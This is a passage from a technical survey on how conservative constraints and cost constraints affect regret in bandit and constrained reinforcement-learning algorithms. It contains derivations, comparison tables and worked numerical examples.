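The lower bounds show that better algorithms cannot remove the factor 1/ρ, so the cause must lie in the constraint. But conservative constraints and cost constraints usually differ in several ways. Most papers on conservative constraints use a running total, while those on strict cost limits apply the limit to every episode. The best policy always satisfies a conservative constraint with slack, but it may reach a cost limit exactly. Some algorithms for cost limits also allow violations, which conservative algorithms never do. Finding out which difference matters requires comparing cases that differ in only one of these ways.

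### Running totals and single episodes

The time scale of the constraint may matter, but it does not alone decide whether the penalty adds or multiplies, since StepMix meets a conservative constraint in every episode and its penalty is still additive. Among the earlier algorithms that Li and colleagues compare, the one with an additive penalty has a cumulative constraint, while the two with a multiplied regret, OptPess-LP and DOPE, have per-episode constraints. A cumulative constraint lets the agent save a budget, which Conservative UCB and Budget-Exploration both rely on.

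The penalty is not additive under a cumulative cost constraint, even though saving is possible there, so saving cannot be what keeps a penalty additive. Zuo and Stradi prove their √T/ρ bound for limits that hold in every episode, so the following derivation adapts their proof and is not a published theorem.

It uses their borderline pair of bandits. In case A, arm 1 exceeds the cost limit of 1/2 by x = 1/(8√T), and in case B it meets the limit exactly. Every other arm loses 1/2 more per round than arm 1 and has a cost at most ρ below the limit.

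1. Let W be the sum, over all T rounds, of the probabilities with which the agent plays the other arms. In case A, its total expected cost exceeds T/2 by at least xT − (x + ρ)W. To respect the limit on the total, the agent needs W ≥ xT/(x + ρ).
2. The agent respects the limit in case A with probability at least 1 − δ, so W is this large with at least that probability.
3. The two cases produce such similar data that the probability of any event differs between them by less than 1/4. In case B, W is therefore also this large with probability at least 3/4 − δ.
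4. In case B, the other arms bring no benefit, and the agent loses W/2. For x ≤ ρ, this is at least √T/(32ρ).

Only step 1 differs from the original, which bounds the probability in each round separately. The derivation uses the constraint only in round T, so an agent that exceeded the running total earlier would gain nothing in the worst case. Step 2 requires the constraint to hold with high probability. If it only had to hold on average across runs, the agent could concentrate its caution in a few of them.

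With ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the agent can play the safest arm about 123 times, which saves 12.3 units of cost, and then play arm 1 for the rest of the run. In case A, arm 1 uses up these savings at a rate of 0.00125 per round. Over a million rounds, the agent has to save about 125 units. Because the best arm never adds to the budget, the agent has to save enough to cover its uncertainty about that arm for the whole run. In a conservative problem, the best arm does add to the budget, so the agent needs to cover only a temporary shortfall.

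The other part of Zuo and Stradi's bound, 1/(dρ), also holds if the running total must stay within the limit after every round. In the swapped pair, two new arms exchange costs between the cases. Adding the total costs in the two cases shows that the new arms can be played in at most a share 2d/(ρ + 2d) of the rounds so far, the same share the original proof allows in each round. The rest of that proof needs only the total number of plays.

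Applying the limit to a running total therefore does not improve how the worst-case regret depends on T, d and ρ. MA-OPS already achieves √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), up to logarithmic factors, while meeting the limit in every episode.

| | Cumulative | Per-episode |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Additive | Additive |
| Cost, worst case | √T multiplied by 1/ρ | √T multiplied by 1/ρ |

### Room to spare at the best policy

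The best policy exceeds the minimum reward of a conservative constraint by

V⋆ − (V₀ − κ) = κ + Δ₀.

This margin is always positive. In the example with V⋆ = 14, V₀ = 10 and κ = 1, the best policy satisfies the safety constraint by a margin of 5 units. Once the agent knows the value of that policy to within 5 units, it can certify the policy as safe and run it in every episode.

Conservative constraints also cannot produce a borderline pair. Arm 1 would need the highest reward of all the arms but, in case A, a reward below the required minimum. The baseline earns more than the minimum, so the arm with the highest reward must too.

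A cost constraint has slack if the best allowed policy has an expected cost below τ. In that case, no policy that exceeds the limit can earn more, because the agent could run such a policy in a small fraction of episodes and improve on the best allowed policy while staying within the limit. A constraint with slack therefore does not reduce the reward that the agent can eventually earn. It restricts only what the agent may do while it learns, as a conservative constraint does.

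In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) analysed both possibilities. One of their motivating examples is an electricity company that uses prices to steer demand and must never overload the grid. Each action is a vector a with expected loss θ·a, where the vector θ is unknown. In every round the agent must choose an action that satisfies θ·Ba ≤ c, where the matrix B and the limit c are known. The slack m = c − θ·Ba⋆ is how far the best safe action, a⋆, falls below the limit.

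In its first phase, the Safe-LUCB algorithm plays random actions from a small region around zero, where every action is safe for any θ up to the assumed maximum length. In the second, it keeps a confidence region for θ, works out which actions are safe for every θ in that region, and plays the one with the lowest optimistic loss.

With a known positive slack, the regret is of order √T up to logarithms, the same as without a constraint. With no slack, the regret bound is of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, these rates are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

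The form of the penalty depends on whether the agent can ever certify a⋆. After n random actions, its error in estimating a cost is of order 1/√n. If m is positive, about 1/m² random actions are enough to certify a⋆. The usual optimistic analysis then applies with no further loss, so the penalty is additive. If m = 0, the agent can never certify a⋆. It loses up to about n during the n random actions and about 1/√n in each later round, for a total of about n + T/√n. The best choice of n is about T^(2/3), which makes the total of order T^(2/3) as well.

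The T^(2/3) rate is not typical of binding cost constraints. In this model the agent sees its losses but not its costs, which it has to infer from what it learns about θ. Playing a⋆ reveals its loss but not necessarily its cost, so the agent needs a separate phase of random exploration. When the agent does see its costs, as with OPB and MA-OPS, it can achieve regret of order √T even without slack at the best policy. As Zuo and Stradi point out, that slack can be zero even if the baseline is strictly safe.

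Safe-LUCB requires the value of the slack to set how long it explores. Amani and colleagues also give a heuristic version that does not require this value, and in their experiments its regret approached the same rate.

The same approach should work for Markov decision processes, although this argument is only a sketch. An agent with a strictly safe baseline could choose at random between the baseline and exploratory policies until it knew the cost of every policy to within the slack. It could then run an optimistic algorithm on the policies it can certify as safe, which by then would include the best one. The length of the first phase would depend on the slack, the baseline's margin and the size of the process, and on T only through logarithmic factors.

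### Every binding cost limit has its own price

The lower bounds for cost constraints describe worst cases, so they do not show whether a typical binding limit also causes regret of order √T. A variation of the same argument suggests that it does, but like the derivation for running totals, this variation is an adaptation and not a published result.

If every best allowed policy in a finite process has a cost of exactly τ, then the multiplier ν, the value in reward of one unit of cost, is positive. The best achievable reward is a piecewise linear function of the threshold, so if its slope just below τ were zero, some policy with a cost below τ would earn just as much. By the multiplier argument, a policy whose cost is y below τ loses at least νy in reward.

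Now compare this process with a twin in which every action costs x/H more, so that every policy costs x more per episode. Let x = √(H/T)/10, and suppose that each cost is randomly 0 or 1, with a mean between 1/4 and 3/4. After T episodes, the probability of any event still differs by less than 1/4 between the two processes. To be safe in the twin, the agent has to choose policies whose costs in the original process average at least x below the limit. With probability at least 3/4 − δ, it also does this when it is in the original process, and there it loses at least

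νxT = ν√(HT)/10.

The agent must not know its baseline's cost precisely enough to tell the two processes apart from that alone. This condition is met if the agent knows only an upper bound on the cost that holds in both processes.

This loss occurs even on easy problems, where unconstrained regret grows only as log T. A binding cost limit raises regret to at least order √T, because the agent must stay below the limit by a margin that shrinks only as fast as its uncertainty about costs.

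The size of the loss depends on ν. In case B of the borderline pair, ν is 1/(2ρ), and the formula gives √T/(20ρ), close to the bound derived directly from the pair. The factor 1/ρ is therefore the worst case of a penalty that depends on ν.

### The same fixed cost in both problems

Written as a cost constraint, a conservative constraint has an initial margin of d = κ. Its lowest-cost policy is the one with the highest reward, so its Slater margin is ρ = κ + Δ₀. Putting these values into the fixed term of Zuo and Stradi's bound gives

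1/(dρ) = 1/(κ(κ + Δ₀)).

Yang and colleagues derive a conservative penalty proportional to Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)). The Δ₀ in the numerator is the reward the agent gives up in each baseline episode. In the swapped pair, the agent loses 1 each time it plays the baseline, so this factor equals 1 and does not appear.

The two terms match because both count the baseline episodes needed to offset exploration. Each try of a new policy uses slack of order ρ, so about 1/ρ² tries use about 1/ρ in total. Each baseline episode restores d, so offsetting this takes about 1/(ρd) baseline episodes.

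But the analogy holds only for the fixed term. Substituting ρ = κ + Δ₀ into √T/ρ would give a multiplicative penalty of √T/(κ + Δ₀), which conservative constraints do not have. Their value of ν is zero, since lowering the cost threshold slightly does not exclude the best policy.

Neither theorem implies the other. In the swapped pair, the two new arms have the same reward but different costs, which cannot happen when the cost is the missing reward. Zuo and Stradi also use that pair only for d ≤ ρ/4, which corresponds to Δ₀ ≥ 3κ. The dependence on the size of the process is known much more precisely for conservative constraints, where the fixed term grows as H³SA, at least for small κ and Δ₀. For cost constraints, the known bounds allow anything from a constant to H⁵S³A.

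### What small violations buy

A conservative agent is also forbidden to violate its constraint, yet its penalty is additive, so a ban on violations cannot by itself explain the multiplicative penalty. When a cost limit binds, however, the multiplicative penalty does depend on the ban.

Stradi and colleagues provide a direct comparison with a simpler algorithm, SV-OPS, which picks candidate policies in the same way as S-OPS but always runs them instead of tossing a coin. It needs no baseline, and no policy has to be strictly safe. Its regret is of order HX√(AT) up to logarithms, with X again about HS, and doesn't depend on 1/d or 1/ρ. The best allowed policy is always among the possible candidates, so the agent never has to use a more cautious one. In exchange, the agent exceeds the limit by a total of up to the same order as the regret, even when episodes below the limit don't offset those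 above it.

The clearest account of the difference comes from Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. Their agent learns by running episodes, without a simulator, and must eventually return a policy whose reward is within ε of the best allowed one. Up to logarithms, it needs

- SAH³/ε² episodes if the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε, and
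- SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) episodes if it may not exceed the limit at all.

The first figure is the best possible even without a constraint. The second is larger by a factor of (H/ρ)², which Vaswani and colleagues also found for agents with a simulator.

The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of both rewards and costs, and only the threshold differs between the two settings. If small violations are acceptable, the algorithm raises the threshold by ε/2. Otherwise it lowers the threshold by ρε/(2H), which requires knowing ρ. With H = 20, ρ = 6 and ε = 1, the threshold is 0.5 above the true limit in the first setting and 0.15 below it in the second.

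The agent adjusts a Lagrange multiplier on cost, as in OptPess-PrimalDual, but it does this repeatedly before each episode and then runs a mixture of the policies it has found. It recomputes its estimates of the transition probabilities only when the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step has doubled, and it rounds the multiplier to a grid. Both measures limit how many combinations of policies and estimates the proof has to consider. Earlier proofs for cost constraints handled the dependence between policies and estimates less precisely, which added a factor of √S to their bounds.

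Liu, Li and Yang bound the regret by introducing π′, the policy that is truly best under the lowered threshold, and splitting the agent's loss into four parts. In the table, y is the amount by which the agent lowers the threshold.

| Part of the regret over T episodes | Raised threshold | Lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best allowed policy minus the value of π′ | At most 0 | At most (H/ρ)yT |
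| Value of π′ minus its optimistic estimate | At most 0 | At most 0 |
| Estimated value of π′ minus that of the policy the agent runs | Small with enough computation | Small with enough computation |
| Estimated minus true value of the policy the agent runs | Õ(√(H³SAT)) | Õ(√(H³SAT)) |

The last part is the ordinary regret from learning and is the same in both columns. The third depends on how many times the agent adjusts the Lagrange multiplier before each episode, so reducing it takes more computing time but no more data. Only the first part, which comes from the mixing argument above, makes an essential difference between the two settings.

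Their theorem on violations completes the picture. Write U for √(H³SAT), and ignore constants, logarithms and the third part of the loss. An agent that lowers its threshold by y exceeds the limit by a total of at most v = U − yT. Its regret is then at most

U + (H/ρ)(U − v).

An agent allowed to exceed the limit by U in total has the unconstrained regret rate. Each one-unit reduction in the allowed total violation raises its regret bound by H/ρ. With H = 20 and ρ = 6, the bound for zero total violation is about 4.3 times the unconstrained bound.

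The lower bound for individual problems has the same structure. If the agent may exceed the limit by v in total, the loss of ν√(HT)/10 becomes ν(√(HT)/10 − v). A fixed allowance therefore makes little difference when T is large, and only an allowance that grows as fast as √T can remove the penalty.

At v = 0, the upper bound is of order √(H⁵SAT)/ρ when ρ is much smaller than H. This is the rate that the earlier lower bounds suggest for processes whose transition probabilities vary between steps, and it is smaller than the DOPE+ bound by a factor of √S, even when the baseline's margin is as large as possible. But only the total violation at the end of the run is zero. A quarter of the way through, the same bound still allows the running total to be U/4 over the limit. It is an open question whether an agent can reach this rate while staying within the limit in every episode.

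Liu, Li and Yang state that their strict figure matches the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, but converting samples directly to episodes gives H⁴ instead of H⁵. The match therefore again assumes, without proof, that transition probabilities that vary between steps make constrained learning harder by as much as they make unconstrained learning harder.

In this analysis, episodes below the limit offset episodes above it, and a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best allowed policy, which lowers the measured regret. The √T rates do not depend on this offsetting. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) counts only the positive part of each episode's loss and violation, and still achieves order √T for both. The best previous algorithm of the same computationally efficient kind achieved only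 T^0.93.

### Limits on single actions

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi et al., 2026) studies a limit on the expected cost of each action. An action is safe if its expected cost is at most τ and every state it can lead to also has a safe action. This limit often rules out the policy with the highest reward, but it need not multiply the regret.

The SVAE algorithm keeps a list of actions that could still be safe. It removes an action when the lower confidence bound on its cost rises above τ, or when the action turns out to lead to a state with no actions left on the list. It then chooses optimistically among the rest. While learning, the agent violates the limit by a total of order H√(SAT) plus a constant, up to logarithmic factors.

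Most of the cost of learning which actions are safe is in the term

S√(AH³ min{T, G}),

where G measures how hard it is to rule out the unsafe actions that an agent can reach by safe routes. An action that exceeds the limit by g contributes 1/g². If ten such actions each exceed the limit by 0.1, then G is 1,000, and if they exceed it by only 0.01, G is 100,000. An action with an acceptable cost can also be unsafe because of where it leads. Suppose that one time in 100 it leads to a state where both available actions exceed the limit by 0.1. Those two actions contribute 200 between them, and the agent needs about 100 tries to reach the state once, so the first action contributes 20,000.

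After about G episodes this term stops growing, apart from logarithms, so the penalty is additive. Zuo and colleagues also prove a lower bound with a term of order √(HSA min{T, G}), so some regret of this kind is unavoidable. This term is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of H√S.

The rest of the bound shows that a constraint can even make learning easier. Its main term is at most of order √(HSAT × Var), where Var is the largest variance in total reward of any safe policy. If the constraint rules out every action with random consequences and the rewards are also deterministic, Var is zero and the regret grows only logarithmically. Zuo and colleagues construct processes that differ only in their costs, with Var ranging from 0 to H/8.

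The agent's freedom to violate the limit during learning matters a great deal here. Suppose the best safe action costs exactly τ and has a clearly higher reward than the alternatives. After T observations, the agent cannot distinguish it from an action that costs τ + 1/T. An agent that must never take an unsafe action would have to avoid both, and its regret would grow in proportion to T. If the limit applies to an episode's expected cost, the agent can mix a risky policy with a safer one and lose only a little reward. A limit on every action rules out this mixing, so when it binds, it can do more than multiply the regret.

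### The criterion

For limits on the expected cost of whole episodes, the penalty multiplies if every optimal allowed policy uses up the limit, the agent has to learn the costs from noisy data, and its total violation must grow more slowly than √T. If some optimal allowed policy stays below the limit, the agent eventually certifies that it meets the limit, and the penalty is additive. If the agent may exceed the limit by a total of order √T, it can run policies near the limit without certifying them first, and the multiplicative factor disappears.

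Parts of this criterion are theorems, and others are inferences from them.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| The penalty of a conservative constraint is additive, on both time scales | Theorems of Wu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues |
| A cost limit forces √T/ρ on some problems if the total violation grows more slowly than √T | Theorem of Stradi and colleagues |
| Cumulative cost limits force √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) on some problems | Adaptation of the proof by Zuo and Stradi |
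| Every binding cost limit causes regret of at least order ν√(HT), if costs are noisy | Adaptation of the same kind of argument |
| Known slack at the best action gives order √T in linear bandits | Theorem of Amani and colleagues |
| Known slack makes the penalty additive in Markov decision processes | Sketch only |
| A total violation of order √T removes the factor 1/ρ | Theorems of Stradi and colleagues and Liu, Li and Yang |

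The least certain case is a process whose slack is positive but unknown. An agent needs at least on the order of 1/m² episodes to measure costs to within m, and until then it cannot tell a slack of m from no slack. In a shorter run, a limit with slack m therefore causes as much regret as one that binds.

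## How large each penalty is in numbers

An additive penalty eventually becomes a small part of the total regret, but a run may end long before that happens. One example is a bandit with A = 10 arms, a baseline gap Δ₀ of 0.1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds. The calculations below drop constants and logarithms unless stated otherwise, so they can be used to compare the penalties but not to predict their actual size.

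Without a constraint, learning costs √(AT), or about 3,162 units of reward. For a conservative constraint with κ = 0.05, the formula of Yang and colleagues adds

AΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) = 1/(0.05 × 0.15) ≈ 133.

A binding cost limit with a Slater margin of ρ = 0.05 can instead multiply the learning term by 1/ρ = 20, which gives about 63,000. The table shows the same calculation with κ and ρ ten times smaller.

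| | κ = ρ = 0.05 | κ = ρ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without a constraint | 3,162 | 3,162 |
| Additive penalty | 133 | 1,905 |
| Total with the additive penalty | 3,296 | 5,067 |
| Total with the factor 1/ρ | 63,246 | 632,456 |
| Always playing the baseline | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Making κ ten times smaller multiplies the additive penalty by 14. With ρ = 0.005, the factor 1/ρ gives a total more than six times what the agent would lose by never learning.

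The factor 1/ρ exaggerates the difference in this example because it describes the worst case, in which the safe policies earn almost nothing. This baseline earns only 0.1 less than the best arm. If the baseline's cost is 0.05 below the limit, then by the mixing argument one unit of cost is worth at most 0.1/0.05 = 2 units of reward. An agent that lowers its threshold enough to cover its uncertainty then loses about three times the learning term, or 9,500, instead of 20 times. With a margin of 0.005, the total is about 66,000. These totals still grow as √T, while the additive penalty stays at 133 or 1,905.

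### Break-even horizons

The additive penalty equals the learning term when √(AT) = AΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)), which gives

T = AΔ₀²/(κ²(κ + Δ₀)²).

The penalty equals the learning term after about 1,800 rounds for κ = 0.05 and 363,000 for κ = 0.005. It falls to a tenth of the learning term after 100 times as many rounds, which is about 178,000 for κ = 0.05 and 36 million for κ = 0.005. After a million rounds, the penalty is 4% of the learning term for κ = 0.05 and 60% for κ = 0.005.

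At break-even, after 1,800 rounds with κ = 0.05, the learning agent has still lost more than an agent that always played the baseline would have. The two terms add up to about 267, compared with about 180 for the baseline. The learning agent overtakes the baseline after about 3,100 rounds. This takes about 24,000 rounds with κ = 0.005 and 1,000 without a constraint.

These horizons grow with the square of the penalty, so they are very sensitive to the missing constants. If the true penalty is ten times as large relative to the learning term, the first break-even moves from 1,800 rounds to 178,000.

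Break-even also comes later in larger problems. In the earlier example with 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, κ = 1 and Δ₀ = 4, the penalty formula gives 256,000, and the learning term reaches that level after about 205,000 episodes.

### Tolerances that shrink with the run

So far κ has been a fixed loss per round. A company might instead limit its total loss over the whole run, κT. If this total grows more slowly than T, κ shrinks as the run gets longer and the penalty is no longer constant.

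| | T = 1 million | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without a constraint | 3,162 | 31,623 |
| Penalty with κ = 0.05 | 133 | 133 |
| Penalty with κ = √(A/T) | 3,065 | 31,523 |
| Penalty with κ = 100/T | 99,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Always playing the baseline | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

When κ is much smaller than Δ₀, the penalty is close to A/κ. If κ shrinks as 1/√T, the penalty grows as √T, like the learning term. The penalty and the learning term are nearly equal at κ = √(A/T), where the total allowance κT equals the regret of unconstrained learning. Wu and colleagues state the general rule that if α shrinks as T^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, the constraint adds regret of up to order T^a. The penalty is therefore of lower order than the learning term only if a is below 1/2.

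If κ shrinks as 1/T, the total allowance is the same for any run length. The agent needs about 1/0.1² = 100 pulls to tell whether an arm is better or worse than the baseline by 0.1. If the arm is worse, these pulls lose 10 units relative to the baseline, so testing ten arms can lose 100. An agent with a smaller total allowance cannot run these tests and has to stay with the baseline, which loses 0.1 per round relative to an arm that is better by 0.1. A larger fixed allowance lets the agent detect smaller improvements, but only down to some minimum size. In the worst case, the best arm's advantage is just below that size, and regret grows in proportion to T.

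A very strict tolerance does little harm when the baseline is nearly optimal, because the agent never loses more than Δ₀T by staying with it. With Δ₀ = 0.0001, that is 100 units over a million rounds.

### The Pareto regret frontier

Lattimore worked out how much regret an agent must accept elsewhere if it wants very small regret relative to one arm. A Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where one quantity can improve only if another gets worse. Here the quantities are the worst-case regrets B₁, …, B_A, where Bᵢ is the most the agent can lose on any problem compared with always playing arm i. Up to constant factors, every algorithm must satisfy

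Bᵢ ≥ min{T, sum of T/Bⱼ over all other arms j}

for every arm i. Conversely, for any set of numbers that satisfies these inequalities, Lattimore gives an algorithm whose regrets are at most 252 times as large.

If the agent treats all arms alike, each regret is √((A − 1)T), or 3,000 with ten arms and a million rounds. If it favours arm 1 and treats the others alike, with regret B relative to each of them, the inequality for arm 1 becomes

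B₁ × B ≥ (A − 1)T = 9,000,000.

Reducing B₁ from 3,000 to 300 raises B to 30,000. At B₁ = 9, B reaches a million, the largest possible loss.

The reason is that testing an arm can lose reward. To keep its regret relative to another arm at 30,000 or less, the agent must detect whether that arm beats arm 1 by more than 0.03 per round, which takes about 1/0.03² ≈ 1,100 pulls. If the arm is worse by 0.03 instead, those pulls lose about 33 units, and if all nine arms are, testing them loses about 300. A smaller B₁ allows less testing, so the agent misses larger improvements.

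A conservative constraint limits the loss relative to the default arm to κT at the end of the run. With κ = 0.05, this limit is 50,000, far above the 3,000 that an even-handed algorithm loses, so the frontier does not increase regret beyond the ordinary rate. It starts to do so when κ falls below about 0.003. At κ = 0.0003, the limit is 300, and regret relative to the other arms rises to at least order 30,000.

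Lattimore's algorithm Unbalanced MOSS reaches the frontier by handicapping the other arms. It ranks arms by an upper confidence bound minus Bᵢ/T, so an arm with Bᵢ = 30,000 needs a bound about 0.03 higher than it otherwise would. The handicap matters most when arms are hard to tell apart. On problems with fixed gaps, UCB with a similar handicap eventually has the same logarithmic regret as ordinary UCB, unless the regret allowed relative to the best arm is almost proportional to T.

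The penalty is much smaller when the agent sees the rewards of all arms in every round. Lattimore cites earlier work in which the agent gives each arm a starting weight w, and its regret relative to that arm is at most of order √(T log(1/w)). Over a million rounds, reducing an arm's weight from 0.1 to 0.001 raises this figure only from about 1,500 to 2,600. The agent can therefore put nearly all the weight on one arm and keep its regret relative to that arm constant, with only a small increase in its regret relative to the others. The trade-off is steep in bandits because the agent has to pull an arm to learn about it.

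### Baselines that try every action

The trade-off is also milder when the baseline tries every action. A company that already shows each of ten pages to at least 1% of its visitors collects data on all ten without changing anything. The baseline's average reward reflects the reward lost to this exploration, so an agent that follows the baseline keeps learning and has no regret relative to it.

The algorithm of Müller and colleagues keeps its expected loss relative to the baseline at or below 1. It starts a new phase each time it doubles the learner's weight. By its own estimates, it can lose at most 2^(k−1) relative to the baseline in phase k, and it starts the next phase only after gaining at least that much. For example, it gains at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 over the first three phases and can lose at most 8 in the fourth, for a net loss of at most 1. The estimates are correct on average, so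 the same limit holds for the true expected loss.

These estimates are reliable only because the baseline tries every action. As in S-OPS, the agent divides each observed loss by the probability of the action it played. If this probability were very small, a single observation could produce a very large estimate and end a phase by accident. If the baseline plays every action with probability at least p = 0.1 and has at least half the weight, no estimate exceeds 20.

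Regret still grows as p shrinks. Suppose a baseline plays action 1 with probability 1 − p and action 2 with probability p. An agent that stays close to this baseline plays action 2 only about pT times, so it cannot detect an advantage smaller than about 1/√(pT). If action 2 is better by that amount, the agent loses about √(T/p) over T rounds. The table compares this unavoidable regret with the algorithm's bound of √T/p for a million rounds.

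| Smallest probability p | Unavoidable regret | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,162 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

When the losses come from fixed distributions, a separate algorithm by Müller and colleagues matches the unavoidable rate.

Müller and colleagues designed their method for games such as poker, where the baseline is a minimax strategy. In a symmetric game, this strategy loses nothing on average against any opponent, but it may fail to profit from a weak one. They tested the method for 1,000 rounds of three-card Kuhn poker and repeated each experiment five times. They limited the learner's actions to those that the minimax strategy uses, because it does not use all of them, and this gave p = 1/3. The algorithm did not lose money to the minimax strategy or to a standard learning algorithm. Against an opponent who always bet with a jack, the minimax strategy won nothing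 extra. The new algorithm started cautiously and then won at nearly the best possible rate, while the standard learner lost money before it began to win.

Hu and colleagues extend this approach to actions that combine several items. Their algorithm, DUET, starts with equal weights on the learner and the baseline. It also adjusts a limit on how badly the learner may do by its own estimates. If the learner exceeds the limit, DUET doubles the limit and restarts with a smaller weight on the learner. If the baseline is clearly worse than the best fixed action, DUET doubles the learner's weight. The user therefore doesn't need to know T, or whether the losses come from fixed distributions.

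The baseline has to use every item but not every combination of items. For example, it might choose items 1 and 2 half the time and items 2 and 3 the other half. It never chooses items 1 and 3 together, but the agent can still estimate that pair's loss because it sees each item's loss separately. In this example, the bound with its constants included guarantees that the agent's expected total loss exceeds the baseline's by at most 100 over a million rounds and at most 128 over 100 million.

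DUET's bounds on regret relative to the best action are much weaker in practice. Against an adversary, the bound is of order √T × log³ T. At a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log³ T is about 2,600, so the bound is about 2.6 million, which exceeds the largest possible loss. With fixed distributions and a single best action, the regret grows more slowly, as log⁴ T.

### Measured prices in dueling bandits

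Deb and colleagues studied conservative dueling bandits, in which the agent learns from users' choices between two items. They measured the safety constraint's effect on regret by running the same algorithms with and without it. An item's score is its probability of beating the best available item, so the best item has a score of 1/2. The constraint requires the total score of the better item in each pair to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total.

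Scores avoid a problem with the safety test in earlier conservative algorithms. That test adds up lower bounds on the rewards of past actions, but comparisons reveal only the difference between two items' utilities, so a lower bound on their total utility may stay loose forever. Deb and colleagues prove that an agent using this test can then have regret proportional to T, even if it knows the baseline's utilities exactly.

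MaxInP-BC, the algorithm for linear utilities, instead bounds how far a pair's average utility is below the best item's. If this gap is at most c, the better item's score is at least 1/2 − c/4. Suppose the baseline's score is 0.4 and α = 0.05, so each round requires 0.38. A pair with c = 0.1 adds at least 0.095 to the budget. A pair with c = 1 may use up 0.13, which the agent needs seven baseline rounds to make up, at 0.02 each.

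Each experiment ran for 10,000 rounds on 50 random problems. A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, handled utilities from a set of 64 random quadratic functions. The safety ratio in the table is the agent's total score so far divided by the baseline's, averaged over the 50 problems.

| | Linear utilities | Quadratic utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Features per item | 10 | 5 |
| Items to choose from | 50 | 40 |
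| Share of items better than the baseline | 14% | 10% |
| Required safety ratio, 1 − α | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Low point of the unconstrained algorithm | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Time it spent below the requirement | About 100 rounds | About 190 rounds |
| Low point of the constrained algorithm | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Constrained regret ÷ unconstrained regret | 1.39 | 2.69 |
| Baseline-only regret ÷ unconstrained regret | 4.9 | 6.6 |

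The constrained algorithms kept the average ratio above the requirement throughout, with regret 1.39 and 2.69 times that of the unconstrained ones. Results from a single run length aren't enough to tell whether a penalty is additive or multiplicative. But with quadratic utilities, most of the extra regret came early, while the unconstrained algorithm was breaking the constraint, as expected from an additive penalty. If the extra regret has stopped growing by round 10,000 and unconstrained regret grows as √T, the regret ratios will fall to about 1.04 and 1.17 after a million rounds.

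Neither constrained algorithm came close to the limit its constraint allowed. With linear utilities, for example, the ratio could have fallen to 0.95 but never went below 0.991. A less conservative algorithm might therefore achieve lower regret under the same constraint. In the tests with quadratic utilities, the penalty was largest when α was small and there were many items. When α was at least 0.05, or there were only ten items, the constrained algorithm did at least as well as the unconstrained one.

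Deb and colleagues tuned the algorithms on separate problems, using confidence widths far below those in their proofs. For linear utilities, the multipliers were 0.05 with the constraint and 0.02 without it. The proofs do not guarantee safety at these settings, so violations are possible, and part of the difference in regret may come from the tuning. Averaging over 50 problems can also hide violations in individual runs.

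### Neural networks

Many practical problems need a more flexible model than a linear one. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) uses a neural network to predict each arm's cost from its features. The agent's total cost must stay below (1 + α) times the baseline's.

The C-SquareCB algorithm favours arms with low predicted costs but sometimes tries the others. An arm whose predicted cost is g above the lowest gets probability 1/(A + γg), where A is the number of arms and γ controls how strongly the agent favours the arm with the lowest predicted cost. With A = 10, γ = 100 and g = 0.1, the probability is 5%. The network provides no confidence bound for a single prediction, so the safety test adds up the predicted costs of all exploratory rounds and allows for their total error. If the total is too high, the agent plays the baseline.

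The penalty is again additive, apart from a logarithm. The bound has the form

√(AT log T) + A log T × Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)),

where κ is α times the baseline's lowest cost and Δ₀ is taken to be the same in every round. The logarithm increases the penalty more than the learning term, where it is under the square root. In the example with A = 10, Δ₀ = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, log T is about 13.8 at a million rounds. The learning term rises from 3,162 to about 11,800 and the penalty from 133 to about 1,840, so the penalty is now 16% of the learning term instead of 4%.

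A second algorithm, C-FastCB, replaces T in the learning term with the total cost of the best policy, up to logarithms. If that policy costs 0.01 per round, the learning term becomes about ten times smaller. The penalty does not shrink in the same way, so it makes up a larger share of the total regret.

In their experiments, Deb and colleagues turned classification data sets into bandit problems. The agent chose a class for each example and incurred a loss of 0.01 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong. The baseline always chose the same class. Over 5,000 rounds on six data sets, both algorithms had lower regret than a conservative algorithm with a linear model. This comparison shows the benefit of a better model, but not how much regret the safety constraint adds, because it leaves out the unconstrained versions. The baseline is also easy to match. With ten equally common classes, random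 guessing has no higher loss on average, so exploration need not use up the budget.

Allowing a few violations can also reduce the regret penalty. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) studies trials in which each farmer's expected result should be nearly as good as under the usual treatment. Its algorithm may break this rule, but the expected number of violations is on the order of the number of features, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm's regret grows only as log² T divided by the smaller of the baseline gap and the gap between the best two treatments.
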